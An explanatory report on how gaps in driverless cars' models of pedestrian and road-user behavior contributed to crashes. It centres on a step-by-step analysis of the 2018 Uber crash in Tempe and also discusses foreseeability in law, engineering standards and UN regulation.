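# Autonomous vehicle crashes traced to gaps in models of road-user behavior

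## How a driverless car predicts what others will do

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a car without a human, from sensing to steering and braking. Its best-known use is the robotaxi, a passenger car for hire. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says it provides more than half a million robotaxi rides a week (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*).

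A robotaxi's driving system has to forecast where other road users (pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks and buses) will go and plan its path accordingly. The parts of the system that make these forecasts, whether engineers wrote them as rules or trained them on data, are called its behavior model. In several crashes between 2016 and 2026, the sensors detected the other road user but the forecast was wrong because the behavior model did not account for what happened next. Two of these crashes changed the industry. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco just after another car had hit her.

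### From sensing to braking

In a hypothetical case, a woman stands at the curb of a two-lane street while a robotaxi approaches in the far lane at 30 miles per hour (13.4 meters per second). When the car is 50 meters away, she steps off the curb, far from any crosswalk, and walks across at 1.4 meters per second. If each lane is 3.5 meters wide, she and the car will reach the same spot in a little under four seconds.

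*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules, each working on the output of the one before. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the same chain in unusual detail in its *Vehicle Automation Report* on the car in the Tempe crash.

The first step is detection, in which software picks out objects from the raw measurements of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Detection passes on only each object's size and position. If it misses the woman, the later steps have no data about her.

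The tracking software then links detections from one moment to the next and treats them as one object. It calculates the pedestrian's speed and direction from this record of positions, called the tracking history. If the software loses track of her, it treats her as a new object with no history and has little to indicate that she is moving.

Classification gives the object a label. Uber's software had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". The forecast of the object's movement depends on the label. If the software labels the woman a vehicle, it predicts that she will follow a lane, as vehicles do.

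Prediction turns the labeled, moving object into one or more future paths. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes how Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, does this. The software draws the scene as a bird's-eye image with about 60 layers of information, one of which can mark whether a pedestrian is holding a phone. From that image it produces a set of weighted paths for everyone in view, up to about eight seconds ahead, and it recalculates them every tenth of a second. If the woman will be in the road in three seconds but none of her predicted paths goes there, the planner gets a wrong forecast even though its picture of the current street is accurate.

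Planning picks a path and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted paths. If the system predicts from the pedestrian's first step that she will cross, the car can stop short of her by braking at just under 2 meters per second squared, as a driver might for a red light. If it reacts only once she enters the car's lane, 2.5 seconds later, the car is about 16 meters away and must brake at roughly 5.5. Allowing another half second for computing and for the brakes to engage raises the required braking above 9, which is about the most that tires can deliver on dry asphalt.

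The last step, control, converts the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers may limit these commands. Uber's 2018 software, for example, capped braking at 7 meters per second squared and relied on the human operator for anything harder. One reason for such limits is that braking hard or swerving in response to a false alarm can itself cause a crash.

In *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers usually test prediction on clean input, as if detection and tracking were perfect. On the road, sensing errors combine with prediction errors and reach the planner. Improving prediction scores in these tests therefore may not make the car safer.

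### Ways to predict a path

The oldest method assumes that an object will continue its current motion. If an object is at position $x_0$ and moves at velocity $v$, then after $t$ seconds it will be at $x_0 + vt$. More elaborate versions add acceleration or turning. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) notes that these physics-based methods remain common in collision warnings but handle interactions and abrupt changes of intent poorly. Until the woman at the curb moves, for example, the method predicts that she will stand there forever. Once she has taken a step or two, it predicts her path fairly well, as long as the system keeps her tracking history.

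A second method assigns a goal first and derives a path from it. When Uber's software labeled an object in a travel lane a "vehicle," it generally gave that object the goal of driving along the lane. Researchers have since built learned versions of this method. Two of them, TNT and DenseTNT, covered in the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), use the center lines of lanes to pick likely end points and then generate a path to each. Working backward from an end point makes long forecasts more accurate, but if a road user's real goal is not among the candidates, the method predicts the wrong path or none.

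Most current methods learn the paths from recorded traffic. The model takes the last few seconds of observation and returns a probability distribution over the next few. Nobody has to label the training data by hand, a Zoox manager told Amazon Science, because the recording already shows where everyone went. But a recording holds only what people did while the sensors were running, and Wang and colleagues call any dataset, however large, a narrow snapshot of real behavior. Most methods make this problem worse by aiming above all to reduce the average distance between predicted and actual positions. A model can do very well on that average and still predict very badly what the rare pedestrian who behaves unusually will do.

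These methods can predict each road user's path separately or several paths jointly. The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) expresses separate ("marginal") prediction as the product of individual forecasts, $p(s_1)\,p(s_2)\cdots p(s_n)$, where $s_i$ is the future path of road user $i$, and joint prediction as $p(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n)$, the probability of the whole combination. Suppose a van and a cyclist meet at a corner and each goes first half the time. Multiplying the separate forecasts gives a one-in-four chance that both go at once. In real traffic that almost never happens, because each watches the other, and a joint model can learn how rare it is.

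Conditional prediction, a middle course, forecasts what one road user will do if another does a particular thing, such as whether a cyclist will wait if the robotaxi edges forward. According to *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025), conditional methods become computationally demanding in dense traffic, and joint methods that predict the future step by step are slow to run.

Joint prediction may not prevent crashes in which one road user affects another. Recorded traffic contains very few collisions, so a joint model trained on it will mostly learn how people avoid each other. The driving system also has to use the combined predictions. In the Cruise crash, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the predicted paths of a car and a pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the system did not consider that possibility.

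### What robotaxis use now

Robotaxis in 2026 rely mainly on learned prediction, though companies build it into their systems differently. Zoox keeps it as a distinct step. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the company's own text reprinted by CleanTechnica, lists five functions: localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) also refers to perception, prediction and planning systems.

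Waymo has merged more of the chain. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model whose final component, the World Decoder, both predicts other road users' behavior and generates the car's own path. The predictions are still a separate output. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows "agent predictions" beside "driving actions". The 2025 post does not specify whether those predictions are joint.

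Tesla goes furthest, with robotaxis that use only cameras and what Nebot and Berrio Perez call an end-to-end design, in which one network turns sensor input directly into steering and acceleration. The service started in Austin in June 2025. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, contrasts this design with competitors' separate modules. The difference is probably smaller than he suggests, because Waymo also trains its components together, from the final output back to the sensors, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

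An end-to-end network can slow down for a pedestrian at the curb without explicitly predicting her path. It still has a behavior model, because its response depends on something it learned about what pedestrians do. But without predicted paths to examine, an investigator would have a much harder time showing that a particular behavior was missing from that model.

Waymo and Zoox also run a second check on the planned path. Zoox's collision checker has its own perception and algorithms. Waymo's check tests every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A check like this should catch a plan that would hit somebody already in the lane. Whether it helps with somebody about to enter the lane depends on the assumptions about behavior built into it.

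### What counts as a gap

A gap is a behavior, or a result of several road users' behavior, that occurred on the road but that the behavior model could not represent or gave no weight. The robotaxi could also hit the woman at the curb for other reasons, which are worth distinguishing from gaps.

Suppose a person wears a dark coat, glare washes out the camera image, and the lidar returns too few points for the software to form an object. The perception system has failed to detect her. The behavior model might have predicted her movements correctly if it had received data about her.

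Suppose the software detects her, tracks her and labels her a pedestrian, but its model includes only pedestrians who stay on the sidewalk or use a crosswalk. Because of this gap in the model, none of the paths it predicts for her enter the road.

The planner can also make a mistake when the forecast is correct. For example, the model may predict a 70 percent probability that a pedestrian will cross, with the right timing, but the planner holds the car's speed because it is configured for pedestrians to stop at the center line.

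Finally, suppose she does stop at the center line, wait, and then walk on when the car is 10 meters away. Even with no delay at any step, a car going 30 miles per hour that brakes at 7 meters per second squared needs about 13 meters to stop. This is a braking limit, as is a limit set in the software, even where the tires could allow harder braking.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Learned models rarely give any behavior a probability of exactly zero, but a probability too small to change any plan, such as one in a million for a crossing, has the same effect as leaving the behavior out. One could also argue that, in the last version, the car should have slowed while she stood at the center line, since people who wait there usually want to get across. The cause would then be a gap or a planning error rather than a braking limit. Real crashes usually involve more than one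 category. In Tempe, unstable labels, a missing behavior and a braking limit all played a part.

Six kinds of gap recur in the crashes:

- A missing behavior: the model has no such action for this type of road user, like the mid-block crossing above.
- A wrong next move: the model includes the action but counts on a different one, as when a driver who was supposed to yield keeps going.
- A wrong pattern of motion: the vehicle moves in a way that its label does not suggest, as when a long bus bends in the middle and its rear does not follow its front.
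- An effect of one road user on another, such as a collision that throws somebody into a new path.
- The state of things after a collision, including where an injured person now is.
- A person not yet visible, for example a child behind a parked van. This differs from a failure to see, because there is nothing yet for the sensors to detect, and only the behavior model could allow for the child.

### Who investigates

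Much of the evidence on American crashes comes through two federal bodies. One of them, the NTSB, reconstructs accidents, determines a probable cause and issues recommendations, but it cannot order a recall or write rules. It also relies on the companies it investigates. After the Tempe crash, Uber supplied the playback of sensor data and simulated how its revised software would have performed, and the chief of staff for Uber's program was a member of the investigating group.

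The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of vehicles and their equipment. It can open a defect investigation, demand records and order a recall. It can also exempt a vehicle from federal standards. Zoox (2025) said in a filing with California regulators that NHTSA did this in August 2025 for its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel. But there is no federal performance standard for automated driving, so developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough, as Axios reported in *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

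For outsiders, the most useful product of NHTSA's work is often the recall filing, in which a manufacturer describes a defect and its remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update. Some filings concern what the car detects rather than how other road users behave. For example, one that Zoox sent to NHTSA in 2026 covers 105 robotaxis whose software may not detect heavy smoke near emergency scenes.

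States can also restrict driverless cars. Nusca reports that on November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them drove into an active construction closure.

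## What it means to say that a gap could have been modeled in advance

Investigators can often establish what a behavior model left out. It is harder to settle whether the developer could have included it beforehand, partly because people who disagree about this are answering different questions. Someone who says yes may mean that similar things had happened before, while someone who says no may mean that no software of the time could have represented them, or that a car that allowed for them would brake too often.

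It is fair to say that a developer could have modeled a gap in advance only if the behavior was known, expressible in a model and usable by the vehicle. No regulator applies these three tests in this form.

### The three tests

A behavior counts as known if, before the crash, it was on record somewhere the developer could have found it, such as crash statistics, research papers or the company's own driving logs. For example, a behavior recorded in pedestrian crash data counts as known even if the developer never looked at the data and no one at the company had thought of the behavior.

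A behavior was expressible if methods available at the time could have represented it. A gap means that the car's own software did not represent the behavior or gave it no weight, so we compare that software with what engineers elsewhere had published or built. Hand-written rules count as well as learned forecasts. For example, a rule could give every pedestrian on a roadway the goal of reaching the far side.

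A behavior was usable if the car could have acted on it in time without too often braking hard or swerving for a danger that wasn't there. Judging this requires examining the crash and every other occasion on which the same rule would have made the car react.

In the case of the woman at the curb, suppose that a robotaxi passes ten people standing near a curb in every mile, and that one in 100,000 of them steps out in front of it. If the car braked hard for all of them, it would do so ten times a mile and be right once in 10,000 miles. Few people would ride in it, and other drivers would often hit it from behind, so "she may step out" fails the usable test as a reason for hard braking. Once she has stepped off the curb, she will probably cross, because most people who step into the road keep going. The car also needs only gentle braking at that point, which delays its passengers by a few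 seconds if she turns back, so the prediction that she will cross passes the test as a reason for slowing down.

### What a fleet's own miles can show

A developer's own logs are the most convenient record of how people behave, but they are a poor record of rare events. Suppose that an event happens on average once in $N$ miles, independently of what happened before. The chance that a fleet drives $M$ miles without meeting it is $(1 - 1/N)^M$, which for large $N$ is very close to $e^{-M/N}$. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

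$$P = 1 - e^{-M/N}$$

Suppose the event happens once in 100 million miles and the fleet has driven 5 million. Then $M/N$ is 0.05 and $P$ is about 5 percent, so the logs probably don't contain the event. The fleet would need to drive 69 million miles for an even chance of recording it and about 300 million for a 95 percent chance.

Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so an event that occurs once every 100 million miles happens about 30,000 times a year nationally, or some 80 times a day. If it injures people, it will appear in police reports and crash databases, but a developer that relies only on its own logs can miss it.

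Even if an event never appears in logs of 5 million miles of driving, the developer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it happens less than once every 1.7 million miles or so.

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, which would give them an 86 percent chance of having met the once-in-100-million-mile event. But on average they would have met it only twice, and two examples are very few for training a model. The formula also holds only if the fleet drives the same mix of roads as everyone else. Robotaxis work mostly in cities, where there are more pedestrians. If the event is five times as common there, the fleet with 5 million miles has a 22 percent chance of having seen it.

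National records lack the moment-by-moment positions that a learned model trains on. A police report may state that one car hit a pedestrian and a second ran over her, which is enough to make the behavior known, but engineers would still have to write a rule for it or build it in simulation. The expressible test covers whether they could have done so at the time.

### How finely to describe the event

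All of these figures depend on what counts as the same event. In San Francisco in 2023, a car hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. That exact combination of vehicle speeds and landing spot had probably never occurred before, but the event is an ordinary result of a common kind of accident if it is described as "a car hits a person, who lands in another lane."

The chance that a fleet has already seen an event depends on how broadly the event is described. If 20 different sequences each happen once in 100 million miles, then one of them happens every 5 million miles on average. A fleet that has driven 5 million miles has a 5 percent chance of having seen any particular sequence, but a 63 percent chance of having seen at least one of the 20.

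Almost any crash can therefore look foreseeable when critics describe it loosely and unprecedented when a company describes it in detail. A reasonable choice is the least detailed description that would still have changed what the car did, if the car had been designed to account for it. This leaves out the make of the other car and the color of the pedestrian's coat, which don't affect what the robotaxi should do. "Something unexpected may happen" is too vague, because it gives the car no reason to do one thing rather than another.

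A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, is a hard case for this rule. A Waymo robotaxi hit and slightly injured a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. According to an NHTSA document quoted in Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution.

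The most general description that would have changed the car's action is something like "a person hidden behind a parked vehicle runs into the road." A car that acted on it would slow down beside every vehicle tall enough to hide a child, which on many city streets means everywhere. The behavior is known and expressible, but arguably not usable under this description, so the rule would excuse the developer.

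That seems wrong, because a slightly finer description does much better: near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby, a child may run out from behind a double-parked vehicle. The map, the clock and the perception system can supply these facts before the child appears. Slowing down for a few blocks, for perhaps half an hour on school days, causes little delay. The danger is hardly obscure either, and Koopman calls it "a Friday at school dropoff."

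If the coarsest description fails only because it applies too widely, an analyst may add back facts that the car could have had before the danger arose. Adding details that came to light only through the crash would introduce hindsight bias. The analyst must then apply all three tests to the same description. Otherwise, the analyst could cheat by switching descriptions between tests, first showing that "pedestrians run into the road" was known and then that slowing down for this particular child would have been easy.

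Choosing how to describe the gap still takes judgment. Each fact added to the description makes the precaution less burdensome, but also makes it less likely that anyone had recorded that combination of facts before. This hardly matters for children near schools, because the danger is so familiar that school zones have their own speed limits. In a more unusual crash, two careful people could choose different descriptions and so disagree about whether the gap could have been modeled in advance.

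### Foreseeability in negligence law

Courts have long faced this problem in negligence cases. A defendant is generally liable only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen, but the exact way the harm came about does not have to be foreseeable. Liability therefore depends heavily on what judges treat as the same kind of harm.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that severely burned an eight-year-old boy. The House of Lords found for the boy because anyone could foresee that a child playing with a lamp might get burned, even if nobody would have expected an explosion. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a lid into a vat of molten cyanide, and a chemical reaction then threw the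 liquid over a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal found for the employer, reasoning that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. The judges could have described the risk as hot liquid burning a bystander, which would have covered both the splash and the eruption, but they chose a narrower description.

Negligence law also has a counterpart to the usable test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is at fault if the burden of a precaution, $B$, is smaller than the probability of harm, $P$, times the size of the loss, $L$:

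$$B < PL$$

For a robotaxi, false alarms are part of the burden. So is the time that passengers lose when the car slows down for nothing.

The expressible test has no such counterpart. If no method of the time could have represented a behavior, it would be unfair to blame engineers for leaving it out of the model. But the company could still have kept its cars away from places where that behavior was likely, and a court may hold it responsible for failing to do so. Koopman suggests something similar about Santa Monica, writing that Waymo arguably should have avoided school scenarios entirely because it was already in trouble for driving past stopped school buses.

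### ISO 21448 and IEEE 2846

Two engineering standards cover similar ground, though their purpose is to guide development and not to assign blame.

ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles*), published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though every component works as designed. Most gaps in behavior models fit that description. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and it has separate clauses on evaluating known and unknown scenarios. In a draft, ISO labeled the unknown hazardous scenarios "Area 3." According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, developers have to prove that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe.

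Validas' *What Is ISO 21448?*, an explainer from a vendor in the field, describes an "unknown" scenario as one that the developers did not consider during design. Once such a scenario comes to light, they have to update the cars to handle it. By that definition, a crossing far from any crosswalk could be unknown to a company whose engineers had overlooked it, although pedestrians have always crossed that way. Under the known test, that oversight would not excuse the gap.

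IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, is closer to the known test. It sets out a minimum set of assumptions that developers have to consider when they build safety models. The assumptions cover other road users' reasonably foreseeable behavior, including limits on their motion. In slides from January 2022, when the standard was in its final draft, IEEE (2022) defined "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence."

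The rate of something that happens once in 100 million miles can easily be measured across the whole country, but not by a fleet that has driven only 5 million miles. But the definition is "credible or measurable," so a developer could not dismiss a behavior just because its own cars had never recorded it.

The slides also list the first situations for which the working group developed assumptions. One is pedestrians in or near a crosswalk, including people who cross against the signal, and another is road users hidden from view at an intersection. None involves a pedestrian crossing far from any crosswalk. The working group noted that the list was not exhaustive, and such crossings clearly meet its definition of reasonably foreseeable. Still, a developer could have worked through every situation on the list and still had the gap that mattered in the Tempe crash. A later guide, IEEE (2024),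 covers how to choose reasonably foreseeable values for a particular scenario and update them as the scenario unfolds.

### The careful and competent driver

Vehicle regulators tend to compare the car with a human driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Under the regulation, such a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable." It must also anticipate critical situations, such as another vehicle cutting in. After a collision that a competent and careful driver would notice, it must respond as traffic law requires, for example by stopping.

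The regulation uses models of a driver to decide which crashes are preventable. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research center, explains that two models separate the crashes the system must avoid from those it need not for three types of highway event.

"Foreseeable" roughly matches "known," and "preventable" roughly matches the timing part of the "usable" test. As in negligence law, there is no equivalent of "expressible." If a crash was foreseeable and a competent driver could have prevented it, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that prediction software was not yet good enough.

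British law uses the same hypothetical driver but reverses the order of the adjectives. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to frame its principles so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." In June 2026, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposed requiring them to be as safe as such drivers, but not requiring them to be safer. The department argues that this standard is already above the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the competent and careful standard and 39 percent opposed it. Participants in workshops for the department often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous.

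For behavior models, it matters a great deal whether a careful and competent driver is one who reacts well once a danger appears or one who slows down before there is anything to react to. Waymo compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, and after the Santa Monica crash it stated that a human would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. Koopman objects that this comparison starts only when the child comes into view, so it leaves out whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously. His reading seems better, since people would not normally describe a driver who passed a crowded school gate at the speed limit as careful, however quick the driver's reflexes. His reading also makes the standard much more demanding where a person is not yet visible.

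The driver standard can be stricter or more lenient than the three tests. A human who sees a collision throw somebody into the road understands at once that a person is lying there. A robotaxi that drove on would fail the driver standard even if no software of its time could have represented the situation. But a robotaxi can look in all directions at once and may react faster than a person. It may therefore have time to act on a forecast that would come too late for any human driver, in which case the driver standard would excuse a gap that the developer could have closed.

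### The UN rules of 2026

Regulation 157 does not cover the city streets where robotaxis mostly operate. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) report in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that a UN forum adopted two broader texts on June 24, 2026. Regulation 185 is for places where regulators approve vehicles before sale, such as the European Union and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is its counterpart for countries including the United States, Canada and China.

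By early December 2026, neither UN Regulation 185 nor the global technical regulation had changed what a robotaxi company must do. In a treaty notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation is only a template. Under the process NHTSA set out in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country starts its own procedure to adopt all or part of it, and explains in writing if it decides it cannot. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking. Behavior after a crash is one of the possible topics.

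Both UN texts keep the human benchmark. As Sandhu and colleagues describe them, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver," and the manufacturer must demonstrate this in a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In effect, the auditor applies the known test before any crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the draft of Regulation 185 had an annex with a table of pedestrian, cyclist and animal behaviors. A manufacturer will find it hard to argue later that a behavior in that table was unknown.

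The draft also had a provision against unreasonable disruption of traffic, which affects how many false alarms are tolerable. A May 2026 proposal for guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, clarifies that the provision permits normal interaction with traffic, such as slowing for traffic lights.

There is still no settled way to measure a car against the imaginary competent and careful driver. Under proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept. They could compare the car with a reference driver or judge its behavior directly, and neither approach would be preferred in advance. A separate proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would stop listing a collision as an example of failure to meet the requirements, on the grounds that some collisions are unavoidable, such as those with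 road users who appear suddenly. Koopman responds to companies that use the word "suddenly" that it is unclear how else a pedestrian could appear from behind an SUV. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the assessment of the competent and careful driver is on the agenda for the UN working group's meeting in The Hague from December 7 to 11, 2026.

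## A pedestrian crossing where the model expected none: Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound side of North Mill Avenue in Tempe, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system was approaching in the right lane at about 45 mph. It had slowed only to 39 mph when it hit and killed her. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up only about a second before the impact.

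The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes an almost step-by-step log of how the software labeled Herzberg and where it expected her to go.

### The last 5.6 seconds

When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 10 feet past the median curb, walking from the car's left to its right. She still had to cross the rest of a widening left-turn area and the whole left through lane before reaching the car's lane.

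The last column of the table gives the steady braking, in meters per second squared, needed from each moment to stop the car before it reached her. The figures are calculated from the NTSB's speeds and distances and rounded to the nearest half. For comparison, a driver stopping for a red light brakes at about 2, and Uber's software could brake at no more than 7.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed |
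|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | 2 |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stays still | 2 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | 2.5 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the left through lane | 3 to 4 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | 4 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | 4 |
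| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's path | 7 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | More than tires allow |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every forecast placed Herzberg outside the car's lane. By then she was partly in it. The software classified her as a stationary unknown object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking toward. Within 0.3 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency.

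The driving system did not brake hard. One second later, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

### Why no forecast had her crossing

The usual explanation is that Uber did not account for jaywalkers. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognize and react to them. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an account in which the software kept mislabeling Herzberg because it had no way to classify a jaywalker. *What's my role?* (2024) gives a different explanation, that the software lost information about her path each time it changed her label.

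Each account identifies a real factor, but three separate properties of the software contributed to the crash, and fixing only one of them would probably not have saved the pedestrian.

The software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, a limitation that made headlines. Adding that goal would have changed nothing in the log, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the software could predict a midblock crossing without the goal, using a pedestrian's observed speed and direction, as long as it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian.

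The NTSB is partly responsible for the confusion. In one passage of its report, it wrote that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk, which implies that her location determined the label. The log better fits the NTSB's description elsewhere in the report, where the software classifies an object before assigning it a goal, and the wrong label and the missing goal are listed as separate failures.

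The software also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the label changed, so it lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving sideways. Keeping the history would have helped, but perhaps not enough. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed "bicycle" and she moved more than a meter and a half toward the car's lane, yet the log records no change in the forecast that she would travel along the left lane. The software seems to have given the lane goal more weight than her sideways movement. A longer history might have changed the forecast, but it's hard to be sure because the NTSB describes the prediction process only as complex.

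The software treated anything labeled "other" as static and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. Uber could have programmed it to assume that such objects kept moving at their last measured speed, but the software discarded Herzberg's earlier measurements whenever it relabeled her "other," so it would have had no speed to use. The change also would not have affected its predictions while it labeled her a "vehicle" or "bicycle," as it did for much of the time.

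The smallest fix that would plausibly have worked combines two changes, neither of which requires the software to recognize jaywalkers. The software would keep an object's history when its label changed, and it would let steady sideways motion override the assumption that objects in a lane follow the lane.

The gap was therefore wider than the headlines suggest. None of the labels the software gave her led it to predict that she would cross the road, and it never labeled her a pedestrian, which might have led to that prediction.

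### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³. A low jerk limit makes stops smoother but delays full braking.

When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a feature Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert the operator that the second had begun. If the hazard remained, the software braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

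Under these rules, the software effectively had no emergency braking for a person who stayed in the car's way. An emergency was by definition a situation that already needed more braking than the limits allowed. After another second at nearly full speed, the car would be closer and would need to brake even harder. The software could therefore brake hard only if the hazard had eased in the meantime, for instance because the car ahead had sped up.

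Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because it was concerned about false alarms. In the weeks after the crash, it had similarly said that it disabled emergency braking under computer control to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior," according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). The NTSB accepted that a momentary pause might be technically reasonable in a developmental system. It objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake to reduce the severity of a crash, because this removed a layer of protection.

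The stopping distance shows how late the software's recognition came. At a speed $v$ and a constant deceleration $a$, a car needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20.1^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 29 \text{ m}$$

At 45 mph the car covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. But this assumes that full braking begins instantly, which the jerk limit ruled out. Building up to 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³ takes $7/5 = 1.4$ seconds (the match with the previous figure is a coincidence). During the build-up the car travels

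$$20.1 \times 1.4 - \frac{5 \times 1.4^3}{6} \approx 26 \text{ m}$$

and slows by only 4.9 m/s, to 15.2. It needs another 16.5 meters to stop from there, so the total is about 42 meters, or 2.1 seconds of travel at 45 mph.

The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. The car had slowed slightly for a planned right turn and was about 22 meters from the point of impact, too close to stop within its braking limits even if braking had not been suppressed. It traveled nearly 19 of those 22 meters during the one-second suppression.

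At 1.2 seconds before impact, the cap on jerk did more harm than the cap on braking. If the car had started braking then under the 5 m/s³ jerk limit, it would have reached Herzberg before its brakes reached full force and hit her at about 35 mph, which isn't much better than the actual 39. Under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, with the same maximum braking, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, a speed that pedestrians are far more likely to survive.

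Tempe police found that the car could decelerate on that road at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it needed a little under 21 meters to stop, which would in theory have left a meter or so to spare. But brakes take time to reach full force, so a reliable stop would have required a forecast earlier than 1.2 seconds before impact.

### What her walking pace would have shown

The simplest earlier forecast was that Herzberg would keep walking. Based on the NTSB's lane widths, she was about 9.2 meters from the center of the car's lane when the radar first detected her. She covered that distance in 5.6 seconds, an average of about 1.6 m/s, which is a brisk walk. *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (2024) uses a mean walking speed of 1.34 m/s in its crossing scenarios.

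If the software had kept her positions from the first lidar detection, 5.2 seconds before impact, it would have had a full second of movement by 4.2 seconds. In that second she walked about 1.6 meters toward the car's lane. Extending that motion puts her in the middle of the lane 4.2 seconds later. The car was about 80 meters away and traveling at 20 m/s, so it would have arrived there at almost the same moment.

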